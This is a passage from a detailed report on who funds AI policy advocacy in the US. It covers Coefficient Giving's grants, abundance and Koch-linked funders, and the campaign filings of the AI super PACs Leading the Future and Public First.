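CSET compiles data on AI investment, semiconductors and government policy. RAND, a large research organisation that works mainly for the US government, has studied how to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Coefficient Giving has also funded work at RAND and the Center for a New American Security on enforcement mechanisms built into AI chips. These subjects overlap with current disputes over export controls.

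Two smaller recipients work closer to officials. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical training in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy writes research for policymakers on how to manage advanced AI. The Center for Responsible Innovation advocates more openly. Open Philanthropy described the center's work in its grant record as "AI-related issue promotion", policy research and education.

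The size of a grant is a poor measure of how much the recipient depends on the funder. RAND could lose $15 million and carry on because its budget runs to hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while a small advocacy group that lost $3 million might have to close. CSET would probably not have existed in the same form without its launch grant. It therefore has no positions from before the grant that could help show whether the funder chose it for its views or the funding influenced them.

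Coefficient Giving did not have much success through these groups in 2024. Berger called that year's policy progress "disappointing", citing California's vetoed AI bill and Senate discussions that led to no meaningful legislation. He had not predicted how strongly opponents would organise, and he wondered whether safety advocates had overreached and contributed to the backlash. The failures he listed were real, and they count against the idea that Coefficient Giving's grants could reliably produce laws, although a funder accused of having too much power has some reason to play it down.

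The organisation has since invested more in this work. In 2026 it hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank associated with the abundance movement.

### One group's dependence on one funder

A reader can estimate how much a group relies on Coefficient Giving by comparing the group's grants in the funder's database with the total revenue and spending on the group's tax return.

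The $3 million grant to the Center for Responsible Innovation can illustrate the method, though the other figures in this example are invented. Suppose the group's returns listed revenue of $5 million in the first year and $2 million in the second, and spending of $3.5 million in each.

Nonprofits generally record a firm promise of several years' funding as revenue in the year they receive the promise. The whole $3 million would then count in the first year, making up 60% of revenue. In the second year the funder's share would be zero, although its money would still be paying salaries. Citing only one year would let an investigator overstate the funder's share or a defender of the group understate it. The fair figure is the share over both years, which is $3 million out of $7 million, or 43%. The funder's share of spending is also 43%, at $1.5 million out of $3.5 million a year.

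Even 43% may understate the funder's influence. If another donor gave $1 million of the group's revenue on Coefficient Giving's recommendation, the database would normally omit that gift. Counting it would raise the total that Coefficient Giving gave or recommended to $4 million, or 57% of revenue.

By October 2025, Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety. It explained that policy groups want several funders because a group's donors affect its standing. A right-of-centre group, for example, benefits from having donors who are recognisably right of centre. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees try to get less than half of their money from any single source.

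A limit on the share of a group's budget that comes from Good Ventures can attract money as well as restrict it. If a group will take no more than half of its budget from Good Ventures, each extra dollar from someone else lets Good Ventures add about a dollar. If the limit is a quarter, each extra dollar lets it add only about 33 cents. The funder has also offered some grantees formal one-to-one matches to encourage them to find other donors.

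Having more donors protects a group if one of them leaves, but it makes the group more independent only if the new donors choose for themselves. Five donors who follow the same adviser may look like broad support to a legislator. However, an adviser's recommendation is weaker evidence of control than a direct grant, because the donor can refuse it. The calculation also cannot be done for CSET, because a university centre does not file its own tax return.

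### Other funders

Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. It directed more than $60 million to AI work in 2025 and was growing quickly in 2026. Coefficient Giving has described Longview's advice as independent of its own.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It gave about $35 million in 2025, and most of its grants go to reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. Tallinn's stated priorities are more restrictive than those of most safety groups in Washington. They include certification for data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. The fund is much smaller than Coefficient Giving, but it is a reason not to treat AI safety donors as sharing one agenda.

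The Future of Life Institute makes grants and also campaigns in its own name. It organised the 2023 pause letter. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the Ethereum network, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. Much of its influence would not show up in a search for grants, because tax returns record an organisation's spending on its own campaigns as staff, advertising and other costs.

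The eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam set up Omidyar Network. In October 2025 it and the MacArthur Foundation led ten foundations in announcing Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme on AI's effects on democracy, work, education and culture. The programme's grantees may support some of the same bills as AI safety groups without sharing their concern about catastrophe. Counting the whole $500 million as AI safety funding would make the field look far larger than it is.

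Adding up the other funders' grants is difficult because the funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving has supplied a large part of the budget of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individual researchers. A total that includes both the original gift and the grants it paid for counts the same dollars twice.

### Wealth from AI companies

Staff of the leading AI companies could soon outspend all of these donors. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that public share offerings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, according to Smith. Spending 10% of that each year would amount to $37 billion. Berger compared this to four or five Gates Foundations, though it would be less than 10% of all US philanthropy.

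The estimate depends on the offerings taking place, on the companies' share prices and on people keeping their promises. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but employees can change their minds. The estimate also depends on the assumed rate of spending. At 5% a year, the total would be $18.5 billion instead of $37 billion. Nobody knows how much would go to AI safety, but even 1% of $37 billion would be $370 million a year, slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed to the field in 2025.

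Semafor's Ben Smith called Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives and expected it to be one of two main channels for the new money. The other is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and planned to give $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he had "basically no idea" how much Anthropic's staff would give. However, Coefficient Giving gave the prospect of new donors as one reason for expanding its grantees now, so that they could use larger sums later.

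This would make the first of the four tests, on financial interest, much harder to pass. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook before he invested in Anthropic, but an Anthropic employee's fortune may be almost entirely in the company's shares. A grantee that supported a rule costly to Anthropic would be asking such donors to accept a loss in both their personal wealth and the money they had left to give. They might still back the rule out of conviction, and many of these employees say they joined the company because they feared the technology. Observers would need to see what the grantees did when Anthropic's interests conflicted with the case for safety.

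According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that their AI policy funding stays independent of any financial interest in those companies. The rule removes one motive critics could point to, but it does not cover what Moskovitz owns personally or the shares held by future donors.

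### What the records leave out

Some of Coefficient Giving's grants are added to the database late or not at all. For 2025, Manifund found $324.3 million under the main AI fund, $26.7 million (about 8%) less than the $351 million the organisation said it had committed. The two totals cover slightly different categories, so the gap is only a rough guide to what is missing, but its small size suggests that the database was a fairly good record of the organisation's AI grants that year. Berger had warned in March 2025 that the database was becoming a less accurate picture of the organisation's work, since more of its money was coming from other donors.

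Moskovitz, Tuna and the staff of AI companies can also give money to candidates or political groups in their own names. A philanthropy's grants database does not list those gifts.

Funding for lobbying arms is harder to trace. The Center for Responsible Innovation is the charitable affiliate of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4) headed by Brad Carson, who also co-founded Public First. The published $3 million grant went to the charity, though research it pays for may also be useful to the lobbying group. The database therefore covers Coefficient Giving's support for research well and its support for policy groups partially, but it shows almost nothing about who else pays for the lobbying.

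## Grant records of the abundance and free-market funders

Coefficient Giving also funds groups that want fewer barriers to construction and technology. In March 2025, then called Open Philanthropy, it launched an Abundance and Growth Fund to spend at least $120 million over three years. Good Ventures committed $60 million and other private donors matched it, according to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025). Patrick Collison, chief executive of Stripe, also contributed. Coefficient Giving did not say in the announcement how much Collison gave or who the other donors were, so readers could trace only about half of the money to a named source.

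At $40 million a year, the abundance fund is small next to Coefficient Giving's AI work, which received $351 million in commitments in 2025. Good Ventures' spending on the fund's causes rose only from about $15 million a year to about $20 million, and other donors supplied the rest of the increase. Good Ventures therefore provides about half of the fund's money, so critics who describe the fund as Moskovitz and Tuna's project are partly right. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that, across all its work, Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, over twice as much as the year before.

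### The funder's reasons

Coefficient Giving argued that regulation and slow institutions create unnecessary scarcity. Its examples were zoning that keeps people out of productive cities, environmental reviews that delay green energy projects, and federal science agencies that burden researchers with paperwork and prefer safe projects. It cited an estimate by the economist Chad Jones that growth in ideas explains about half of the rise in US output per person over the past 50 years. Another estimate, by Ben Jones and Larry Summers, put the social return on a dollar of research and development at $14.40.

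Those returns alone were too low to justify the fund. Coefficient Giving compares its grants with giving cash to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and in early 2025 it wanted each dollar to do about 2,100 times as much good. It estimated that ordinary research funding did only 70 times as much, so an innovation grant had to do about 30 times as much good per dollar as ordinary research funding. It valued an extra home in a US city with tight housing restrictions at just over $400,000, so a housing grant qualified if it was likely to produce one new home for every $200 spent.

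No charity can build a home for $200, so the case depends on changing laws. At that price, the almost $27 million that Open Philanthropy had given for housing reform since 2015 would need to have produced about 135,000 homes. Its grantee Open New York campaigned for City of Yes, a rezoning that New York's planning department expected to add 80,000 homes over 15 years. That would be more than half of the required homes if Open New York deserved all the credit. But city officials and many other groups also worked for the plan, and nobody can observe what the city would have done without the grants.

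Coefficient Giving also saw a political opening, as Kamala Harris had promised to cut red tape for housing and Donald Trump had signed an order on energy costs. Coefficient Giving limited the commitment to three years because political conditions can change quickly.

The announcement did not mention AI. Its reasons make sense without any plan to help AI companies.

### Grants by field

Housing is the fund's oldest field. In 2015, Open Philanthropy began funding "yes in my backyard" (YIMBY) groups, which campaign for more homebuilding. The fund inherited this work and has also supported groups outside the United States. Open Philanthropy listed a $500,000 grant to YIMBY Melbourne, in Australia, under the new programme.

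Open Philanthropy gave more than $20 million to innovation policy between 2021 and the fund's launch. The largest known recipient is the Institute for Progress, which studies scientific research, skilled immigration and emerging technologies. It received $9,341,660 over three years from 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for Progress*, which reproduces the funder's description of the award. Open Philanthropy was a founding donor, so the institute, like CSET, has no positions from before the funding to compare with its later ones.

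In 2023 the institute worked with the National Science Foundation on new ways to fund risky research. Convergent Research, which works in the same field, sets up temporary scientific organisations to reach specific technical goals. In May 2025 the new fund gave Convergent Research a two-year grant of $1.1 million, according to Longterm Wiki.

Energy is a newer field for the fund. The launch announcement listed it among the areas the fund "may" support, along with changes to clinical trials, non-compete agreements and occupational licensing. Coefficient Giving now lists energy as one of the fund's main areas, and clinical trials and the government's capacity to carry out its plans as emerging ones. Its description no longer mentions non-competes or licensing. Neither the announcement nor the current description divides the $120 million among the fields, so the few known grants cannot show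 which field receives the most.

Movement-building covers the conferences, writers and organisations that connect these causes. Open Philanthropy sponsored the Abundance 2025 conference in Washington. It also invested in *The Argument*, a magazine about abundance and economic growth that began publishing in August 2025, according to an Open Philanthropy newsletter. Such an investment may not appear in a list of grants, but it could affect public debate more than many grants do.

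The fund's first permanent head was Matt Clancy, who had run the innovation programme (Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the New Leader of Our Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025)). According to Coefficient Giving, Institute for Progress co-founder Caleb Watney joined it in 2026 to lead AI policy work and also oversees the fund. Critics can fairly point to this overlap in leadership, but it is weak evidence of a joint plan in earlier years, when different people ran the programmes.

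### Collison, Emergent Ventures and Arnold

Some of the ideas behind the fund came from progress studies, a movement that studies why science, technology and living standards advance faster in some times and places than in others. Collison and the economist Tyler Cowen proposed it as a field of research in a 2019 essay in *The Atlantic*. The movement's supporters generally pay more attention to science and entrepreneurs than to legislation. Open Philanthropy was an early supporter of Roots of Progress, one of the movement's main organisations.

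Cowen had already started Emergent Ventures in 2018 at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. The programme makes quick, small grants to individuals with ambitious ideas, and its initial funding included $1 million from the investor Peter Thiel's foundation. In 2020 Collison and Cowen helped create Fast Grants, which used the same approach to give more than $50 million to scientists working on Covid-19. Most of this money paid for people and experiments rather than work on abundance policy.

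These projects connect donors whom critics often place in separate camps. Collison worked with a centre that has long received Koch money, and he later gave to a fund that got half its money from Good Ventures. The most likely explanation is a shared interest in faster science. Nothing in their records suggests a common position on AI regulation.

Arnold Ventures is the philanthropy of John Arnold, a former energy trader, and his wife, Laura. It supports research and advocacy on many public policies, including infrastructure permits. The Arnolds give partly through a limited liability company, which, unlike a private foundation, does not have to publish a list of its grants. One small gift appears in the records of the Niskanen Center, a moderate think tank in Washington, which received $53,454 for climate work in December 2023. The Arnolds' total spending on abundance causes is unknown and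 cannot be estimated from this gift.

### What the book changed

Klein and Thompson's *Abundance* gave these separate causes a common argument. The book says American liberals spent decades helping people pay for housing, health care and education while supporting rules that limited the supply. California could not finish its high-speed railway, for example, and cities with liberal voters blocked new homes. *Abundance* makes a similar complaint about science, where researchers spend up to 40% of their time on grant applications and other paperwork.

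Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's *Abundance* often calls for a more capable government. The book supports public money for research and an industrial policy for clean energy, and it argues that California should employ its own railway engineers and rely less on contractors. A libertarian donor could agree with its chapter on zoning and reject much of the rest, so a grant to an "abundance" group is not good evidence of the donor's view of government.

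Coefficient Giving announced the Abundance and Growth Fund a week before the book *Abundance* was published, after the donors had made their commitments, so the book did not create the fund. The announcement did cite the forthcoming book as a sign of momentum, along with an abundance conference in Washington the previous October. The book probably affected donors mainly by giving them a single name for causes that had raised money separately. Someone who cared about housing could now support permits for power lines as part of the same movement. Gyauch-Lewis's *New Documents Detail Nine-Figure, Silicon Valley–Funded Abundance Movement* describes other fundraisers' large ambitions, based on leaked documents from a group called the Abundance Network.

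### The Koch-linked network

Free-market groups had their own donors long before the book. The most important for technology policy is Stand Together, a network built around the industrialist Charles Koch. Hundreds of other donors each give it at least $100,000 a year, according to InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center. Its funding is therefore more accurately described as "Koch-linked" than as "Koch's money".

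Much of the network's policy giving passes through Stand Together Trust, a charity. Its annual spending rose from $41.1 million in 2020 to $158.7 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Stand Together Trust*. The trust received $152.8 million in contributions in 2024. Of that, $63 million came from the Charles Koch Charitable Fund and $50 million from a sister charity, Stand Together Foundation, according to the trust's tax return, *Form 990* (2025). The remaining 26%, about $40 million, came from donors whose names are not public.

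The trust gave away $132 million that year. The Abundance Institute, a think tank in Logan, Utah, that works on AI and energy policy, received $5,720,600. This was the fourth-largest grant on the list, behind two education organisations and a free-speech group. It was still only 4% of the total, since the trust also supports many schools, charities and legal groups. Among other recipients with an interest in technology or building were:

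- TechFreedom, a technology policy group: $280,000
- The Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power and other technological answers to environmental problems: $250,000
- The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group: $220,000
- The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank: $215,908
- Yes In My Back Yard, a housing group in San Francisco: $50,000

The trust described nearly all of its largest grants as general operating support, which lets recipients decide how to spend the money. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much of it paid for work on AI. The trust's grant letters prohibit lobbying and political uses, but a think tank can still publish research that others use in a lobbying campaign.

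The Abundance Institute's founder, Christopher Koopman, helped launch the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University in 2018, according to the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*. That centre received $395,318 from Stand Together Trust in 2024 and $500,000 from the Charles Koch Foundation. Koopman had worked on technology policy for years before he founded the institute, so the Koch network could have known his views before it funded his new organisation. This history fits the network choosing him for his existing views better than it fits the money shaping them, though it doesn't show whether the institute would have survived without the money.

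Funding for Mercatus is much harder to trace. Stand Together Trust reported a direct grant of $71,730 to the centre in 2024. But the Charles Koch Foundation's *Form 990-PF* lists $23,675,637 for the George Mason University Foundation, 37% of what the Koch foundation paid out that year. The university foundation can pass gifts to Mercatus or to other parts of the university, and the return does not separate them. The trust also made two smaller gifts to the university foundation, so the two funders' combined support for Mercatus could have been anywhere between about $72,000 and $23.8 million, and the returns do not establish the actual total.

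Stand Together Trust also has a financial interest in AI. In 2024 it put $4.5 million into Trust Ventures AI Fund, an investment partnership of which it owned more than 99%. Its share was worth $6.3 million at the end of the year, about 2% of the trust's assets. The trust's tax return does not list the companies in which the partnership invested. Any profit should go to the trust and its charitable work, so the stake is a weaker motive than a donor's personal shareholding, but it is still relevant to a grantee's independence. Coefficient Giving had a similar problem before it adopted its 2026 rule against keeping such stakes.

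The network's political spending is separate from its technology grants and much larger. Stand Together Chamber of Commerce gave Americans for Prosperity, the network's main campaigning organisation, $130 million in 2024 and $121 million in 2025, according to Kindora's *About Stand Together Chamber of Commerce*, a summary of the funder's giving. The 2024 payment nearly equalled all of the trust's grants. But Americans for Prosperity campaigns on taxes, health care and many other issues, so these sums don't measure opposition to AI regulation.

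### Groups with company money or mixed donors

Technology companies openly fund Chamber of Progress, a trade association that describes itself as centre-left. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google lobbyist, founded it. Its corporate partners have included Amazon, Apple and Google, and the group says its partners have no vote or veto over its positions. It publishes their names, so readers can see which businesses might benefit from its work, but its public tax returns do not have to show how much each one pays.

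The Niskanen Center is more typical of think tanks with several kinds of donor. Its published list of funders shows about $3.1 million in general support, some of it for more than one year (Niskanen Center, 2024). The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation committed $1 million over two years. Bank of America gave $100,000, and Stand Together gave $150,000, about 5% of the total. No single ideological camp or industry dominated the named donors.

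Even this unusually open list does not identify the people behind two gifts that make up 36% of the general support. National Philanthropic Trust, which sponsors donor-advised funds, gave another $1 million, and an anonymous donor gave $125,000. Stand Together Trust gave $2.7 million to National Philanthropic Trust in the same year, but nothing in the records indicates that the Koch network secretly increased its support for Niskanen this way. National Philanthropic Trust handles money for many donors, and the think tank's $1 million could have come from any of them.

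### Eight organisations and their funders

In the table, "funder" means the amount comes from the donor's own grant record, and "recipient" means the organisation that received the grant published it. The amounts cover only the grants named, not each group's full budget.

| Organisation | Main known funder | Amount | Year | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | Coefficient Giving | $9,341,660 over three years | 2023 | Funder |
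| Convergent Research | Abundance and Growth Fund | $1,100,000 over two years | 2025 | Funder |
| YIMBY Melbourne | Abundance and Growth Fund | $500,000 | 2025 | Funder |
| Abundance Institute | Stand Together Trust | $5,720,600 | 2024 | Tax return |
| Center for Growth and Opportunity | Charles Koch Foundation and Stand Together Trust | $895,318 combined | 2024 | Tax returns |
| Mercatus Center | Stand Together Trust | $71,730 | 2024 | Tax return |
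| | Charles Koch Foundation, through the university | Unknown | 2024 | Unknown |
| Niskanen Center | Hewlett Foundation | $1,000,000 over two years | 2024 | Recipient |
| | Stand Together Trust | $220,000 | 2024 | Tax return |
| Chamber of Progress | Technology companies | Unknown | Since 2021 | Unknown |

The Institute for Progress received the largest award in the table, but it came to about $3.1 million a year. The Abundance Institute received almost twice that from Stand Together Trust in 2024. Free-market donors therefore funded technology policy on a similar scale to Coefficient Giving, at least for these two think tanks. The tax returns cover 2024, before the Abundance and Growth Fund existed, so they cannot show whether the Koch-linked network gave more in response to it.

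Some groups receive money from funders with very different politics. RAND, one of Coefficient Giving's main AI policy recipients, also received $400,000 from Stand Together Trust in 2024. A shared funder is therefore not enough to prove a shared agenda, since by that standard RAND would belong to both the AI safety network and the free-market one. Determining whether abundance groups' positions on AI follow their funders' interests requires evidence about what the groups say and do.

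## Campaign finance filings of the AI super PACs

The super PACs' FEC filings show most clearly who is paying to elect or defeat candidates on each side of the AI fight. Grant records rarely show this. Journalists covering the filings often confuse different sums. A network may announce more than its super PACs have received, and the super PACs may receive more than they spend on advertisements. Leading the Future, the main opponent of strict AI rules, announced in spring 2026 that its network had raised more than $140 million. Industry-backed super PACs had spent $27.9 million on independent expenditures by 6 November, according to Gage.

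### Leading the Future's donors

Four people supplied 99% of the $75.54 million that Leading the Future's main committee had raised by 31 March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each. Transformer reported that the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000 through a technically separate company because Perplexity is a government contractor and may not pay for election campaigns.

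Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), which the watchdog filed with the FEC in May, puts the investors' spending much higher, at over $125 million. It lists $50 million from the Andreessen Horowitz firm as well as $25 million from each founder, but the committee's total is too small to include both. The complaint probably counts the same $50 million twice, since FEC data can list a partnership's gift under the company's name and again under its members' names.

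The network's announcements are harder to reconcile with the filings. NOTUS (2026) reported that the network claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and to have $70 million left. The main committee's filing for that period showed $50.3 million raised and $39.3 million left, and its two affiliated super PACs held about $10 million more. The other $20 million in cash was presumably in the network's nonprofit, Build American AI. That leaves more than $50 million of the announced total unexplained. Unless the nonprofit spent that much within months of its launch, the announcement probably included pledges that donors had not yet paid.

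Two later events fit that explanation. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Greg Brockman pulled a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI staff. This appears to have been a second gift, because Gage's November guide still listed the couple's original $25 million.

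Leading the Future received little new money after March. It began April with $51.1 million, transferred $20 million to its affiliates and ended June with $31.5 million. It reported no donations from July to September. An employee of Ron Conway, an investor who had given $500,000 to one of the affiliates, said Conway regretted supporting the network, according to Hashim and Irwin. Together with Brockman's withdrawal and Conway's regret, the quarter without donations suggests that some donors had lost confidence in the group, although with more than $20 million in the bank it could afford to go a quarter without them.

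### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied its structure from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. Fairshake collects money mainly from Andreessen Horowitz and the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple. According to Citation Needed, it passes the money to one committee that supports Republicans and another that supports Democrats. It also has an affiliated nonprofit. Leading the Future likewise has American Mission to support Republicans, Think Big to support Democrats, and an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI.

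The two networks share a strategist, Josh Vlasto, who is a spokesman for Fairshake and one of the two leaders of Leading the Future. Vlasto once worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. The other leader, Zac Moffatt, was digital director of Mitt Romney's Republican presidential campaign, according to Fortune (2025).

Investors had reason to copy Fairshake. In 2024 it spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, and it helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic from Ohio. A news article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu put its spending on those elections at $200 million and noted that a major crypto bill later became law. The sequence doesn't prove that the money produced the law. By June 2026, Leading the Future's committees had raised $75.8 million for the election cycle, compared with $204.3 million for Fairshake's.

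Leading the Future's main committee had bought no election advertisements itself by spring 2026. It funds two party committees, Think Big and American Mission, and had given each $20 million by the end of June. Conway's $500,000 went to Think Big. American Mission received $250,000 from a company linked to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

The same donors can pay for opposite messages because there is a committee for each party. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative outlet Bellingcat. A Think Big advertisement praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA". Another advertisement described Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". American Mission spent $747,550 supporting Gober, according to Transformer's *What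 the first AI elections tell us*.

The network's spending was less balanced between the parties than its structure. By June it had spent $6.7 million supporting Republicans, $5.1 million supporting Democrats and $6.2 million opposing Democrats, but nothing opposing Republicans. Most of the difference probably comes from the primary involving Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote an AI safety law and was running for Congress as a Democrat. By October the network had spent $8.2 million against him. The network did not always support candidates who shared its views on AI. It spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

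Leading the Future has since added other committees. It gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, which works on state elections and has supported Byron Donalds for governor. Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centres, had spent $2.51 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina by 1 December, according to Transformer. The super PAC had reported no donations through 30 September, so the public record did not yet show who funded this spending.

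Most of Build American AI's spending does not appear in FEC data because the group concentrates on issue advertising. As part of this work, it used vendors to recruit left-of-centre influencers on TikTok and Instagram, according to a Wired investigation relayed in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future gave the nonprofit $5 million in 2025. However, the committee's balance was only $11 million less than it had raised, and $10 million of that difference went to the two super PACs. At most about $1 million can have reached Build American AI from that account, so the rest of its money must have come from elsewhere.

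### The Delaware companies

The filings show more about Leading the Future's donors than about its contractors. By late April 2026, Think Big had paid Lantern Production Consultants about $6.5 million, or 96.8% of its spending, and American Mission had paid Summit Ridge Media Group about $4.1 million, or 94.4% of its spending. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites an Intercept analysis that put the payments by late October at $21.3 million to Lantern and $17.4 million to Summit Ridge, a total of $38.7 million. The super PACs paid this money to the companies, so it is not evidence of hidden donors.

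Campaign Legal Center alleges that the two companies exist to hide the businesses that do the work. It has no record of the companies paying anyone else, so its argument is circumstantial. Both companies were registered on 30 October 2025, about a month before American Mission began buying election advertisements. Neither has a website or appears to have customers outside the network. Yet American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for television and digital advertising, text messages, consulting, website services and bank fees. Campaign Legal Center thinks such a new company could hardly have done all this alone.

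The legal question is whether the companies operate independently of the super PACs. Campaign Legal Center argues that they are extensions of the super PACs, which would then have to name the final recipients. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal, and the FEC cannot settle the matter because it lacks a quorum.

Campaign Legal Center speculates in *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* that the contractors may want to avoid publicity for opposing AI regulation, or may fear that politicians will punish them for working with both parties. It has made similar complaints about a super PAC and a Texas candidate with no connection to AI, so the practice is not unique to this industry. The practice harms voters mainly by keeping them from learning who makes the advertisements, including whether the same firms write the network's pro-MAGA and anti-MAGA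 messages.

### Public First and Anthropic's gifts

Public First also has a committee for each party. Its Democratic co-founder, Brad Carson, runs Jobs and Democracy, and its Republican co-founder, Chris Stewart, runs Defending Our Values. A third super PAC, also called Public First, gives money to both committees. Public First's committees get much of their money from the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, whereas Leading the Future's affiliates get theirs from its super PAC.

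Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action, $20 million, in February 2026. It said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy (WYSU, 2026). A second gift in July brought the total to the $40 million that Gage reports. Anthropic specified that the first $20 million could not be used to "influence federal elections". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the company's gifts in general as under the same restriction. On paper, Anthropic's corporate money has therefore not paid for the network's campaign advertisements.

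Some of the money for those advertisements came from six members of Anthropic's staff, who gave a total of $3.15 million, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Chief executive Dario Amodei gave $1 million in May, and Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff, gave $999,900 in June. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research, gave $400,000. The largest named donor from outside the company was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. He told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending.

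More of the money came from people whose names are not public. Public First Action had already passed at least $5.5 million to the super PACs, and it gave Jobs and Democracy nearly $10 million more in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Together these transfers equal about two-thirds of the $23.3 million the network had spent on elections by October.

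The public record doesn't establish that the network is "funded chiefly" by Anthropic, as Citation Needed describes it. Public First Action announced at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, and Anthropic had given $20 million by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). If the announcement was accurate, at least $60 million came from others. Anthropic's July gift would bring the total to more than $100 million and Anthropic's contribution to $40 million, which is less than 40%. Anthropic is the largest publicly named donor, but an anonymous donor could have given more.

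The Leading the Future network discloses more about the donors behind its election spending than Public First does, so Public First is more vulnerable to accusations of using dark money.

Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, told public radio that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic employees are prominent among the named donors, which supports her view. But Public First has also received money from employees of Google and OpenAI. Corporate loyalty cannot explain the OpenAI employees' gifts, because they help oppose a network that OpenAI's own president funds. Anthropic employees may have both personal conviction and the value of their shares as reasons to give, so the filings cannot show which motivated them.

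By October, Public First had spent $13.2 million (56% of its money) supporting Bores. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, bringing the total to $21.4 million, close to the $21.3 million that Sledge found in FEC records. The race accounted for about 42% of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries.

Both networks had spent far less on the general election by 26 October, about a week before the vote. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million and Public First $1.1 million. Public First had recently given another $3 million to a separate super PAC that supported Scott Wiener, a California Democrat and longtime advocate of AI safety. That gift would not appear in a count of Public First's own advertisements.

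Two smaller super PACs worked alongside it. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of Ripple, funded You Can Push Back, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street funded Dream NYC. Transformer reported that a government accountability group said Dream NYC's close ties to the Bores campaign raised concerns about illegal coordination. Larsen's role shows that donors from the same industry can divide over AI, since Ripple is one of the main funders of Fairshake, the network that Leading the Future copied.

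### Populists, Meta and Trump's allies

The committees that Gage calls AI populist have different donors and spend less. Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance, which receives money from AI-industry employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. It had almost $400,000 at the end of June, and in mid-October it reported $1.65 million in new donations. By then it had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported.

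Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending the same month. Its leaders are Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. Gage lists Democratic donors among the populists' backers but does not link particular donors to Tomorrow Together.

On the industry side, Alliance for a Better Future spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa. Gage treats it as an ally of Leading the Future and not as part of the network.

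Meta has concentrated on state politics. According to the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, it pledged money to two groups, one for California and one for races in other states. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on Texas state primaries, including races for comptroller and the legislature. Meta owns data-centre sites in Texas, where officials have clashed over whether to regulate data centres. State committees generally report to state agencies, so a tracker built on federal records will miss much of this spending.

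Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) with undisclosed donors, supports President Trump's AI agenda. Trump's longtime adviser Taylor Budowich leads it, and White House adviser David Sacks backs it. The group planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI policies and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. It planned to spend at least $100 million, according to The Nation. This would be more than all the AI super PACs had spent by 6 November, but a pledge is weak evidence of actual spending.

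| Super PAC | Position on AI rules | Main known sources of money | Amount on record |
|---|---|---|---|
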